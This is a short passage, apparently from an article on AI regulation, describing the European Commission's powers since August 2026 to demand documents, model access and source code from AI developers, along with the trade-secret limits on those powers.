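The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine developers that refuse. It could use these powers to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the MPs, if it needed that evidence to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. But it has to protect trade secrets, and the code of practice allows developers to publish summaries of their safety reports instead of the full reports, with commercially sensitive details removed.
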